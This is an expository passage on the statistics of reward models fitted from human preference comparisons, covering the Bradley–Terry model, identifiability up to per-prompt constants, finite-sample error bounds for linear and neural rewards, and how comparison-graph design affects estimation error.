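# Finite-sample guarantees for reward models estimated from preference data

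## How reward models are fitted and what a finite-sample guarantee states

A reward model is a function that assigns a number to a response to a prompt, with higher numbers for better responses. Developers of large language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. Developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or harmless response, and because most people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one.

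A reward function fitted to a finite number of comparisons differs from the one that would describe people's preferences exactly. A finite-sample guarantee is a theorem that bounds this difference after n comparisons, under certain assumptions. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves such a theorem for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features of the response. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves one for neural networks, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves one for models that estimate both the average value of a response and how much that value varies. The central statistical model, now called the Bradley–Terry model, is much older than language models. According to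 *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to estimate the "playing strengths" of competitors, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952.

### From comparisons to scores

One record of preference data consists of a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label C, which is 1 if the judge preferred y₁ and 0 if the judge preferred y₂. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source because political positions change. The person preferred the second answer. The label does not record whether the name or the caveat led to the choice,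 or how much better the second answer seemed.

To get from labels to scores, one has to assume some link between the two. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the usual one:

P(C = 1) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the true reward function and σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a preference probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.731, a gap of 2 gives 0.881 and a gap of 5 gives 0.993.

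The formula follows from a simple picture of judgement. Suppose the judge perceives the value of each response as its reward plus random noise, and picks whichever response comes out higher. If the noise comes independently from a Gumbel distribution (a slightly lopsided bell curve), the difference between two noise terms follows a logistic distribution, and the Bradley–Terry formula results. Thurstone had proposed normal noise in 1927. When every response has the same known noise variance, one can choose units so that the preference probability is Φ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The units matter when comparing numbers across papers: a gap of 1 means a probability of 0.731 in the first model and 0.841 in the second. (Letting the variance differ between responses in an unknown way creates a separate difficulty.)

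*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, useful because it gives a simple loss. Neither formula above describes what human values are.

That loss is the log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the candidate reward function gives to the judge's label, averaged over all n records. If the candidate scores the response the judge preferred 1 higher than the other, the loss on that record is 0.313; if it scores it 1 lower, the loss is 1.313. Minimising the average is the same as maximising the likelihood of the labels. The minimum achievable loss is well above zero. On a pair with a true gap of 1, even the true reward function has an expected loss of 0.582, because 27% of judgements go against the better response. The proofs therefore use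 the excess loss, which is the expected loss of the estimated reward function minus that of the true one.

As Liu and colleagues describe, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. The network below that layer turns each prompt-response pair into a list of features, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B. If training adjusts only the new layer, fitting reduces to logistic regression on the difference between two feature lists. Developers usually train the whole network, so the linear theory covers a simplified version of what they do.

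### What comparisons cannot reveal

Both formulas depend on the reward only through the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Adding any function c(x) of the prompt to r(x, y) leaves every preference probability unchanged, because c(x) cancels in that difference. It is therefore impossible to determine c(x) from preference data, however much is collected. Zhao states the invariance as a proposition, and the cancellation is the whole proof.

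In preference data for language models, judges compare answers to the same prompt, so even an unlimited sample would determine a Bradley–Terry reward only up to a separate additive constant for each prompt. A score of 3 on a medical question and a score of 1 on a request for a poem therefore don't show which answer is better, and a high score doesn't mean that an answer is good in any absolute sense. The constants don't affect the ranking of answers to a single prompt. Statisticians often describe the reward as identifiable "up to an additive constant", which is accurate for tournaments, where there is only one free constant.

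The distance between an estimated and a true reward function has no definite value until a convention fixes the constants that preference data leave undetermined. Zhu and colleagues require the coefficients of their linear reward to sum to zero, while Luo and colleagues require the rewards of all possible responses to a prompt to sum to zero. Under either convention, the resulting error bound is effectively a bound on differences in reward.

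### One pair, compared a thousand times

A single pair of responses is enough to show most of what a guarantee involves. Suppose the first response's true reward is 1 higher than the second's, so that a judge prefers it with probability 0.731, and that we collect 1,000 independent judgements of the pair. The maximum likelihood estimate of the preference probability is p, the share of judgements that favour the first response. The estimate of the reward gap is the logit of p, log(p/(1 − p)), which is the inverse of the logistic function.

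By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share of yes outcomes in n independent yes-or-no trials differs from the true probability by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043. So with probability at least 95%, the observed share lies within 0.043 of the true probability, 0.731.

The logit has slope 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 5.09 at p = 0.731, so an error of 0.043 in the probability becomes an error of about 0.22 in the gap. Because the logit is curved, the exact range is slightly asymmetric, and shares between 0.688 and 0.774 give estimated gaps between 0.79 and 1.23. A theorem for unknown rewards cannot use the slope at the true value, so it has to assume a range for the rewards and use the largest slope in that range. Allowing larger reward gaps therefore makes the bound looser.

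The error band narrows slowly as data is added, and halving it from ±0.22 to ±0.11 would take 4,000 judgements in total. Cutting the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% at the original sample size widens the band only from ±0.22 to ±0.31, because the width depends on the logarithm of the failure probability.

A small sample can also make the estimated gap infinite. With ten judgements instead of 1,000, there is a 4.4% chance that the first response wins all ten, in which case the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows. Fang and colleagues, in their survey of the Bradley–Terry model, note that the same happens whenever one competitor beats every opponent it meets. The theorems on reward models avoid this problem by assuming a bound on the true reward and restricting the estimate to functions that respect a bound.

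### Reading a guarantee

With constants left out, the bound that Fang and colleagues prove for their variance-aware model has this shape: with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ C · [ K^(−α/d) + √((K + log(2/δ))/n) ].

Here d is the number of features, α measures how smooth the true functions are (roughly, how many derivatives they have), K is the number of adjustable coefficients in the fitted functions, and C is a constant. As K grows, the first term falls and the second rises.

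The meaning of "error" depends on the norm, the rule that combines the mistakes at all prompts and responses into one number. Fang and colleagues use the root-mean-square error over the distribution of responses in the training data. This average can be small even when an individual error is large. An estimate that is perfect on 9,999 responses out of 10,000 and wrong by 10 on the last one has a root-mean-square error of only 0.1. Zhu and colleagues in effect use the root-mean-square error in the predicted gap over the pairs that people actually compared, so a kind of response absent from those pairs contributes nothing. Luo and colleagues sum the squared errors over all responses to a prompt before averaging over prompts, so rarely compared responses count as much as any others. This requires an extra assumption that the comparisons connect all the responses well enough. A bound on the largest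 single error would be stronger than any of these and is harder to prove.

The failure probability δ is defined over datasets. If the data were collected many times, at most a fraction δ of the datasets would yield an estimate that violates the bound. The guarantee does not mean that a fraction 1 − δ of the responses have accurate scores.

The sample size n is the number of comparisons in the work on reward models, but the number of competitors in much of the literature on tournaments. Fang and colleagues use two samples, one of comparisons and one of labels on single responses, and the size of the smaller one determines their rate.

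The theorems assume that the comparisons are independent, that the preference model is correct, and that the reward is bounded and either linear or smooth. They also concern the exact minimiser of the loss, which gradient descent may not find when training a large network. Luo and colleagues explicitly leave optimisation aside. Liu and colleagues point out that developers often choose the next comparisons based on earlier answers, which can violate the independence assumption.

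The constant C is the least satisfying part of the three theorems because they establish only that it exists. Unlike the single-pair calculation, which had no unknown constants, they don't let anyone put in n = 50,000 and calculate an error. They show only how the error scales with n, K and δ.

### Bounds, limits and exponents

Readers easily confuse a non-asymptotic bound, which holds at every sample size, with consistency or asymptotic normality. Consistency means that the error tends to zero as n grows, but the estimate can still be very poor at any particular n. Asymptotic normality means that the error, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution with a known variance. This gives practical confidence intervals, but they are approximate, and the theorem does not bound their error at a given n. In the single-pair example, the normal approximation gives ±0.14 for the gap, while Hoeffding's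 inequality gives ±0.22. The Hoeffding interval is wider because its guarantee holds at n = 1,000 without relying on a limit.

An upper bound limits how badly an estimator can do, so a looser bound does not show that a method is worse. Zhu and colleagues study judges who rank K responses at once, and compare two ways of using the ranking. One fits the probability of the whole ranking, and the other splits it into pairs and treats these as separate comparisons, as OpenAI did for its InstructGPT model. The estimate from the whole ranking has the smaller variance in large samples, but its finite-sample bound has an additional factor of K². They attribute this discrepancy to their analysis of the whole-ranking method, which is probably loose.

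A more mundane trap is that some papers bound the error and others its square. Both Fang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues arrive at the exponent −α/(2α + d), up to notation and logarithmic factors. The former state it for the error and the latter for the squared error, so the exponent in the second paper has to be halved before anyone compares the two. Take smoothness α = 2 and d = 4 features for illustration:

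| Result | Quantity in the theorem | Rate for the error itself | Data needed to halve the bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues, linear reward | error | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| Fang and colleagues, mean and variance | error | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as much |
| Luo and colleagues, neural network | squared error | n^(−1/8) | 256 times as much |

Even on one scale the rows are not a league table, since the norms, the data and the assumptions differ.

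### Where the error comes from

Stochastic error comes from having a finite sample. Approximation error remains because the chosen class of functions cannot represent the true reward exactly. Luo and colleagues separate the two in a short lemma, which shows that the excess loss of the fitted network is at most the excess loss of the best network in the class plus twice the largest discrepancy, over all networks in the class, between the loss on the sample and the expected loss. Enlarging the class reduces the approximation error but raises the stochastic error, because a larger class can fit more of the chance variation in the sample. The bounds for flexible models come from choosing a class size that balances the two errors.

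A preference model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters gives the true preference probabilities. Suppose that judges prefer response A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. To match these rates, the Bradley–Terry model would have to give A a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A, which is impossible. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the log-loss is lowest when all three rewards are equal, and the model then predicts 50% for every pair. Each prediction is off by 20 percentage points, and neither more labels nor a larger network will change that. For 100 responses, there are 4,950 pairwise preference probabilities, and the Bradley–Terry model has only 99 free parameters to fit them. A guarantee that assumes the model is true does not account for the error that misspecification causes.

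### Three quantities called variance

Papers on reward models use the word "variance" for three things that respond differently to more data.

People differ in how much they value a response. Half of the readers may love a joke that the other half find tasteless. Fang and colleagues represent this spread by giving each response its own normal distribution of values, with a mean and a variance to estimate. Because the spread is a property of the audience, collecting more labels improves the estimate of it but does not reduce it. The Bradley–Terry model also has a spread, but it is the variance of the Gumbel noise (about 1.64), which is the same for every response.

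The noise in one label is the variance of a single yes-or-no judgement, p(1 − p). In the example, p = 0.731 and the variance is 0.197, close to the maximum of 0.25 at even odds. The variance does not depend on the source of the uncertainty. If each judge labels the pair once, 73.1% agreement can come from judges who are all uncertain to the same degree or from two groups with fixed, opposite preferences, and the labels look the same in both cases.

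Sampling uncertainty is the variance of the estimate itself, and it is the only one of these uncertainties that shrinks as the sample grows. For the gap in the example, it is approximately 1/(n·p(1 − p)), or 0.0051 at n = 1,000, which gives a standard error of 0.07. The label noise, p(1 − p), is in the denominator, so for a fixed sample size the variance is smaller when the labels are noisier. Liu and colleagues express this relation using Fisher information, a measure of how much information one observation provides about a parameter. For a given difference in features, a comparison is most informative when its outcome is hardest to predict. If judges preferred the first response 95% of the time, each label would be much less noisy, but the standard error of the gap after 1,000 judgements would be twice as large.

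## Linear rewards: the basic bound and its dependence on the reward range

Zhu and colleagues write the linear reward as r(x, y) = θ*·φ(x, y). The vector φ(x, y) holds the d known features of response y to prompt x, and θ* holds the true weights, which must be estimated from the labels. The features stay fixed, as they do when training adjusts only the new output layer of a language model. Feature vectors have norm at most L and weight vectors have norm at most B.

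For the i-th comparison, let zᵢ = φ(xᵢ, y₁) − φ(xᵢ, y₂) be the difference between the two feature vectors. A candidate θ predicts a reward gap of θ·zᵢ, and the estimate θ̂ is the allowed weight vector with the lowest log-loss. The lemma of Zhu and colleagues then reads: for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ).

Σ, which Zhu and colleagues call the data covariance, is the average of the matrices zᵢzᵢᵀ. The matrix I is the identity, and ‖v‖_M is √(vᵀMv). The curvature constant is γ = 1/(2 + e^G + e^(−G)), where G = 2LB is the largest reward gap the assumptions allow. When the comparisons cover every direction in which the weights can vary, one can set λ to zero, and the bound becomes a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n)/γ.

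The lemma as printed has LB in the exponents of γ. The proof correctly uses 2LB, because rewards range from −LB to LB and so the rewards of two responses can differ by as much as 2LB. If LB = 2.5, the printed formula gives γ = 0.070 and the correct one gives 0.0066, which changes the number of comparisons needed for a given error by a factor of 111.

### The proof

The proof treats the compared pairs as fixed, so only the labels are random. It shows that the slope of the loss at the true weights is small, and that the loss curves upwards fast enough for the minimum to be nearby.

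The gradient of the average log-loss ℓ at θ* is minus the average of Vᵢzᵢ, where Vᵢ = Cᵢ − σ(θ*·zᵢ) is the label minus its true probability. Each Vᵢ has mean zero, so the gradient at θ* differs from zero only because of chance variation in the labels. Zhu and colleagues measure its size in the norm of the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹. The squared norm is VᵀMV, where V is the list of all n residuals and M is 1/n times the projection onto a space of at most d dimensions. The projection removes most of the label noise, leaving only the part that d weights could fit. Since a yes-or-no label has variance of at most 1/4, the expected value of VᵀMV is at most d/(4n). An inequality for quadratic forms of sub-Gaussian variables (variables with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution) then gives a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, with an added term of order log(1/δ)/n.

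For a predicted gap t, the second derivative of the log-loss is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) = 1/(2 + e^t + e^(−t)), whichever response the judge preferred. It equals 0.25 at t = 0 and falls towards zero as t moves away from 0 in either direction. If all predicted gaps lie between −G and G, the second derivative is at least γ, so the loss has curvature of at least γ‖v‖²_Σ in every direction v.

Now let Δ = θ̂ − θ*. Because θ̂ minimises the loss, ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ*), and a Taylor expansion around θ* gives

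(γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ −∇ℓ(θ*)·Δ ≤ ‖∇ℓ(θ*)‖_(Σ⁻¹) · ‖Δ‖_Σ.

The second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing by ‖Δ‖_Σ leaves an error of at most 2/γ times the size of the gradient, and inserting the bound on the gradient finishes the proof. (Zhu and colleagues drop the factor ½, which their constant C absorbs.)

The argument is short enough to carry the constants through, although the lemma does not state them. With λ = 0 the result is

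‖Δ‖_Σ ≤ (1/γ) · √( (d + 2√(d·ln(1/δ)) + 2·ln(1/δ))/n ).

For d = 10 features, a failure probability of 5% and rewards that never differ by more than 1, an error of at most 0.1 requires about 70,000 comparisons. So in the linear case one can calculate an error from a sample size, if one assumes a value for the largest reward gap.

### Directions that the data never compare

‖Δ‖²_Σ is the average of (Δ·zᵢ)², the squared error in the predicted gap, over the compared pairs. Suppose one feature is response length, and every comparison in the data is between two responses of equal length. The length entry of every zᵢ is then zero, so changing the weight on length from 0 to 3 doesn't affect the predicted gaps on the data, the loss, or the norm. The guaranteed error can therefore be near zero even though the weight on length is arbitrary.

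Thin coverage is a milder form of the same problem. For a new pair with feature difference w, the error in the predicted gap is at most ‖Δ‖_Σ · √(wᵀΣ⁻¹w). If 1% of the comparisons differ in length, each by one unit and unrelated to the other features, then the second factor is 10 for a new pair that differs by one unit of length alone. Getting the same guarantee for that pair as for an average pair in the data would take 100 times as many comparisons. (A policy trained on the reward may produce just such pairs, which is why the step from reward to policy needs assumptions about coverage.)

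The lemma gives no useful bound in a direction with no comparisons, even though the term λI gives every direction some weight. Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes the two terms under the root equal. With this λ, the lemma bounds the error in such a direction by √2·C·B, which does not shrink with n and adds nothing to the assumption that neither weight vector is longer than B.

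No dataset can identify the weight on a feature that depends only on the prompt, because that feature cancels in every zᵢ. This is the linear version of the free constant c(x). Requiring the weights to sum to zero does not generally solve the problem, because it removes only the direction in which all weights change by the same amount. That is the right direction to remove only when each weight is the reward of a single item.

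### Items on a list, and the graph of compared pairs

That special case, which was studied first, has a fixed list of d items, and the j-th weight is the reward of item j. Each zᵢ then has a 1 for the first item in the comparison, a −1 for the second, and zeros elsewhere. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues analysed this setting in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) for the Bradley–Terry model, Thurstone's model with equal known variances, and other models with a similar shape. The lemma of Zhu and colleagues generalises the upper bound from that paper.

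The items form a graph in which two items share an edge if anyone compared them. Each edge is weighted by that pair's share of the comparisons. The matrix Σ is the Laplacian of this graph, and its eigenvalues describe how well the comparisons connect the items. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the differences between them. The second smallest, λ₂, is the spectral gap. It is zero if the graph is disconnected, and small if only a few comparisons link two large groups of items.

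In the Laplacian norm, the squared error of the maximum likelihood estimate is of order d/n for every connected graph. The sum of squared errors in the items' rewards does depend on the graph, and Shah and colleagues bound it by a constant times d/(λ₂n). The eigenvalues of the Laplacian add up to 2, so λ₂ is at most 2/(d − 1), and this bound is at best of order d²/n.

A small example shows how much the graph matters. Suppose ten items have equal rewards, and 9,000 judgements are divided over either a chain, where each item is compared only with its neighbours, or a complete graph, where every pair is compared equally often. If a pair is judged m times at even odds, the variance of its estimated reward gap is about 4/m.

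| | Chain | Complete graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs compared | 9 | 45 |
| Judgements per pair | 1,000 | 200 |
| Spectral gap λ₂ | 0.011 | 0.222 |
| Root-mean-square error over compared pairs | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Standard error of the gap between items 1 and 2 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Standard error of the gap between items 1 and 10 | 0.190 | 0.063 |

In the chain, the only route from item 1 to item 10 passes through nine links, so the variances of the nine estimated gaps add up to 9 × 0.004 = 0.036. In the complete graph, the 200 direct judgements alone would give a variance of 0.02, but combining them with the eight routes through a third item, each with variance 0.04, reduces it to 0.004. The chain would need 81,000 judgements to reach the same variance between items 1 and 10. With 100 items, the chain would need 99 times as many judgements as the complete graph to match its variance.

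The two designs nevertheless have the same error in the Laplacian norm, because that norm measures error only on compared pairs, which in a chain are the neighbours. The response-length example showed the same limitation. A guarantee in this norm therefore looks equally good for a well-designed dataset and a badly designed one.

A design can be good without comparing many different pairs. A star, in which one central item is compared with each of the others, has only d − 1 pairs, the same number as a chain, but Shah and colleagues show that it achieves the best possible order, d²/n. Any two items in a star are at most two steps apart. For the chain, they prove an upper bound of order d⁴/n and a lower bound of order d³/n. At equal rewards, the chain's large-sample variance grows like d³/n, which matches the lower bound. It also agrees with their conjecture that the correct order for every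 graph is the sum of the inverse nonzero eigenvalues, divided by n. They prove the corresponding statement only for judges who report a noisy numerical value for each reward gap. In their simulations with Thurstone's model, the complete graph and the star had the lowest errors, while the chain and a "barbell" of two dense groups joined by a single edge had the highest.

*Rank Centrality* (2012), by Negahban, Oh and Shah, arrives at the spectral gap through a random walk. The walk moves between compared items, going from i to j more often the more often j beat i. With two items and a reward gap of 1, it spends 73.1% of the time at the better one in the long run. In general, as Fang and colleagues explain in their survey of the Bradley–Terry model, the long-run share of time spent at an item is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so the rewards can be recovered from the shares. The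 spectral gap measures how quickly the starting point stops affecting where the walk is. A bottleneck in the graph slows this down and also makes rewards on opposite sides hard to compare.

### Why no estimator can do better than d/n

Shah and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order d/n for the squared error in the Laplacian norm, which holds for every estimator once the sample is large enough. The proof uses a set of candidate reward vectors, exponentially many in d, that are all roughly ε apart in this norm. For any two candidates, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of labels they would produce is at most a constant times nε². This divergence measures how well data can tell the two distributions apart. Identifying the right candidate requires information proportional to d, so if nε² is much smaller than d, every estimator will often pick the wrong one and be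 off by about ε/2. The squared error is therefore at least of order d/n, and the maximum likelihood estimate has the minimax rate.

Later work bounds the largest error over all items, which is needed to get the ranking right. According to the survey by Fang and colleagues, if each pair enters the data at random with the same probability, the largest error tends to zero once that probability is of order log(d)/d, which is also the threshold for a random graph to become connected. For 1,000 items, this is roughly 0.7% of all pairs, or about 3,450 pairs, up to a constant factor.

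A list of items describes a leaderboard of language models well but reward modelling poorly. Since judges compare answers to the same prompt, the graph of responses splits into at least one separate piece per prompt, and a reward model with one free number per response would learn nothing about new responses. Shared features connect the prompts, because a comparison under one prompt informs the weights that score answers to all the others. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two cases by giving each item its own reward plus a linear effect of many features, of which only a few matter. The model is identifiable only if the comparisons connect all the items and the feature differences still vary independently after removing whatever the item rewards could explain. The paper's error bounds also require enough comparisons across every division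 of the items into two groups. In the example above, 1,000 judgements link items 1–5 with items 6–10 in the chain, compared with 5,000 in the complete graph.

### What a wide reward range costs

The number of comparisons in the basic bound grows with 1/γ², and γ falls exponentially as the largest gap G grows. For G = 5, γ = 1/(2 + e⁵ + e⁻⁵) = 1/150.4 ≈ 0.0066. The third column below uses the bound with explicit constants for d = 10 and a 5% failure probability. As a benchmark, the last column gives the number of judgements of a single pair with a true gap of G needed for a large-sample standard error of 0.1.

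| Largest gap G | γ | Comparisons for an error of 0.1, by the bound | Judgements of one pair for a standard error of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (limit) | 0.25 | 43,000 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 70,000 | 509 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 244,000 | 952 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 61 million | 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 1.3 trillion | 2.2 million |

The two columns measure different things, so the useful comparison is within each column. Increasing the gap from 1 to 5 multiplies the requirement by 875 in the bound and by 30 for the single pair.

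The factor of 30 reflects a real lack of information in the labels. At a gap of 5, the worse response wins about once in 149 judgements, and these rare upsets are the only evidence on whether the gap is 4, 5 or 8. There is a 51% chance of seeing none in 100 judgements. The number of judgements needed for a given precision therefore grows with 1/γ, however the labels are analysed. This affects the whole dataset if every comparison pairs a strong answer with a weak one. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 theorem that the labels suffice for a finite estimate when, however one splits the items into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. Restricting the weights keeps the estimate finite when this condition fails, but the estimate then tends to sit at the edge of the allowed range, so the restriction rather than the labels determines its value.

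The second factor of 1/γ comes from slack in the proof, at least for large samples. The proof uses the label noise at even odds and the curvature at the widest gap, but no pair has both. In the Bradley–Terry model, the variance of a label and the curvature of its loss both equal p(1 − p), so labels have almost no noise when the loss is nearly flat. Once n is large enough for the estimate to be close to the truth, the two effects partly cancel, and the squared error in the covariance norm is at most of order d/(γn) instead of d/(γ²n). To estimate a gap of 5 for one pair to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the explicit bound requires about 24 million judgements, while the normal approximation requires 58,000.

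More slack comes from applying the widest gap to every comparison. The curvature is an average over the data, and close pairs contribute far more of it than lopsided ones. If a tenth of the comparisons had gaps below 1 and covered the features in the same proportions as the rest, they alone would guarantee a curvature of about 0.02, three times the value in the theorem for G = 5. (Later work lowers the exponential factor by choosing which pairs to compare.)

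The value G = 2LB can also be far too pessimistic, because it is reached only if a feature vector points exactly along the weight vector. In 4,096 dimensions, the inner product of two vectors with random directions is typically about 1/64 of the product of their lengths. If rewards of typical size 1 came from such vectors, LB would be 64, and e^(2LB) would have 56 digits. Real features and weights are not random relative to each other, but the calculation shows why γ should not be computed from the vectors' lengths. The proof works with any G that bounds the reward gaps on the compared pairs under both the true and the fitted weights.

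Zhu and colleagues describe their bound as optimal by an argument like that of Shah and colleagues. This holds for the dependence on n and d, but not on the reward range. For the Bradley–Terry model, the upper bound of Shah and colleagues on the expected squared error contains the factor 1/(4γ²), and their lower bound contains the factor 4γ. When the largest reward gap is 5, these factors are about 5,700 and 0.027, so they differ by a factor of more than 200,000, before accounting for the bounds' unspecified constants. The lower bound is also misleading because it falls as the range widens. The worst-case error cannot fall, since a wider range includes every reward vector that a narrower one does. Shah and colleagues show separately that the worst-case error is infinite if nothing limits the rewards, so some assumption about the range is necessary.

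### Rankings of K responses

Judges often rank several responses to a prompt at once. The usual model for this is Plackett–Luce, in which the judge picks each response as best with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. For K = 2 responses this is the Bradley–Terry model, and for larger K the order of any two responses still follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

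Splitting each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs gives the simpler guarantee of the two ways to fit such data. Zhu and colleagues prove the same bound as for single comparisons, except that n is now the number of rankings and Σ is averaged over all pairs within them. K does not appear in the bound because the curvature and the possible noise in the gradient both grow by a factor of K(K − 1)/2. The extra pairs therefore do not improve the guarantee, so rankings of nine responses, which contain 36 pairs each, get no better a bound than a single comparison per prompt.

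For the likelihood of the whole ranking, the bound has the extra factor of K² already mentioned and a worse curvature constant, γ = e^(−4LB) = e^(−2G). At a largest gap of 5, the worse constant makes the error bound about 146 times larger. The constant reflects a stage at which two poor responses compete with much better ones, so neither has much chance of coming first. But if the better responses do come first, the judge later has to choose between the two poor ones directly, and the worst-case constant doesn't account for how informative that choice can be about the gap between them.

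The printed proofs for rankings contain an error. They bound the squared length of the whole noise vector by an amount of order d + log(1/δ), but the vector has nK(K − 1)/2 entries and its squared length grows with n. The projection argument from the proof for pairs fixes this step, and both theorems still hold with the same dependence on K.

The whole-ranking likelihood is still more precise in large samples, because splitting wrongly treats the pairs as independent. If a judge ranks A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C follows from those two judgements. Three separate comparisons could come out in eight ways, but three responses can be ranked in only six. As Fang and colleagues note in their survey, the split estimate therefore maximises the likelihood of a model with a false independence assumption. It still converges to the true rewards, because the model's formula is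 correct for each pair taken alone.

If all K responses have equal rewards, the variances of both methods can be calculated exactly. Splitting rankings into pairs then requires about 6% more rankings than the full likelihood for the same precision when K = 4, and 14% more when K = 9. The dependence between pairs has a larger effect on precision than the choice of method. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs but gives only about as much information as 12 independent comparisons with the full likelihood, or 11 with splitting. In a simulation with three random features and between 10 and 500 rankings, Zhu and colleagues found that both methods' errors fell as the sample grew. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for K = 9 than for K = 4.

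Shah and colleagues also study a kind of label that takes less effort to give, where the judge only picks the best of m items. The squared error in the Laplacian norm is again of order d/n, and m affects only the constant. They treat m as small and fixed because people can hold only a few options in mind, and they cite a recommendation from psychology to ask for comparisons of no more than seven items.

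## Neural networks and other flexible reward functions

If the true reward is not linear in the known features, the linear estimate has an approximation error that more comparisons don't remove. A neural network can represent many more functions, which makes this error smaller. But the d in the bound d/n then needs a replacement, because the number of weights in a network is a poor measure of how many different reward functions the estimator has to distinguish using the labels.

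### Counting functions instead of weights

Suppose the true reward function is one of M candidates. Let p be a label's probability under a candidate, and p* its true probability. The squared Hellinger distance h² is 1 minus the sum of √(p·p*) over the two possible labels, averaged over the comparisons that the data may contain. It is 0 if the candidate's preference probabilities are all correct.

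For one random comparison, the expected value of √(p/p*) at the observed label is 1 − h². For n independent comparisons, the square root of the whole likelihood ratio therefore has expected value (1 − h²)^n, which is at most e^(−nh²). By Markov's inequality, the candidate fits the labels at least as well as the truth with at most this probability. For a candidate with h² above log(M/δ)/n, the probability is below δ/M. Adding up over all M candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum likelihood estimate satisfies

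h² ≤ log(M/δ)/n.

The mean squared error in the preference probability is at most 2h². With a million candidates, 10,000 comparisons and a 5% failure probability, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.058. With a trillion candidates, this bound rises only to 0.078. As in the linear case, dividing the bound by the smallest slope of the logistic function gives a bound on the error in the reward gap. If no gap exceeds 1, an error of 0.058 in the probability corresponds to an error of at most 0.29 in the gap.

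Most useful classes are infinite, so the proofs approximate them with a finite set of functions. An ε-cover is a set of functions such that every member of the class is within ε of one of them everywhere, and the covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest such set. Bracketing numbers count pairs of functions, one lower and one upper, such that every member of the class lies between the two functions of some pair. The upper function is useful because two probabilities near zero can be close to each other and still have very different logarithms. Bounded rewards keep the probabilities away from zero, so covers and brackets then lead to the same rates.

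For linear rewards with d weights, the covering number is at most (1 + 2LB/ε)^d, so its logarithm is roughly d·log(1/ε). Setting ε = 1/n recovers the linear rate d/n with an extra factor of log n. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) assumes similar growth, with log N(ε) at most d_F·log(R/ε) for some constants d_F and R, and that no probability in the class falls below a fixed minimum. The paper applies maximum likelihood to an expert's recorded actions and shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's behaviour and the estimate shrinks in proportion to d_F/n, up to logarithms and terms for the numbers of steps and actions. The same kind of argument works for preference data, because a class of reward functions combined with the Bradley–Terry formula is also a family of probabilities.

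### The fastest possible rate for a smooth reward

If all one knows about the reward is that it is smooth, no finite d_F exists. Suppose the reward has smoothness β and takes d inputs between 0 and 1. To describe it to within ε, one can cut the input cube into cells of side s, where s^β is about ε, and record a few coefficients for each cell. There are s^(−d) = ε^(−d/β) cells, so log N(ε) grows like a power of 1/ε instead of a logarithm. Balancing the squared approximation error ε² against ε^(−d/β)/n gives

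squared error ≈ n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

Stone proved in 1982 that this is the minimax rate for estimating smooth functions. An example with β = 2, d = 10 and a million comparisons, ignoring constants, shows why no estimator can do better. The cube divides into about 19,000 cells of side 0.37, with about 52 comparisons in each. A smooth bump that fits inside one cell can be about 0.14 high, and 52 noisy labels are too few to show whether it is there. The true reward could have such bumps in any combination of cells, so every estimator will get many cells wrong.

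### The theorem for deep networks

Luo and colleagues study fully connected networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. They start from the lemma that splits the excess loss into a stochastic part and an approximation part, then bound each part in a separate proposition.

The proof bounds the stochastic part by taking a cover of radius 1/n, applying Hoeffding's inequality to each function in it and adding up the failure probabilities. For a network with p parameters and D layers, the logarithm of the covering number is of order D·p, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of responses. The sample loss therefore differs from the expected loss by at most order √(D·p/n) for every network in the class.

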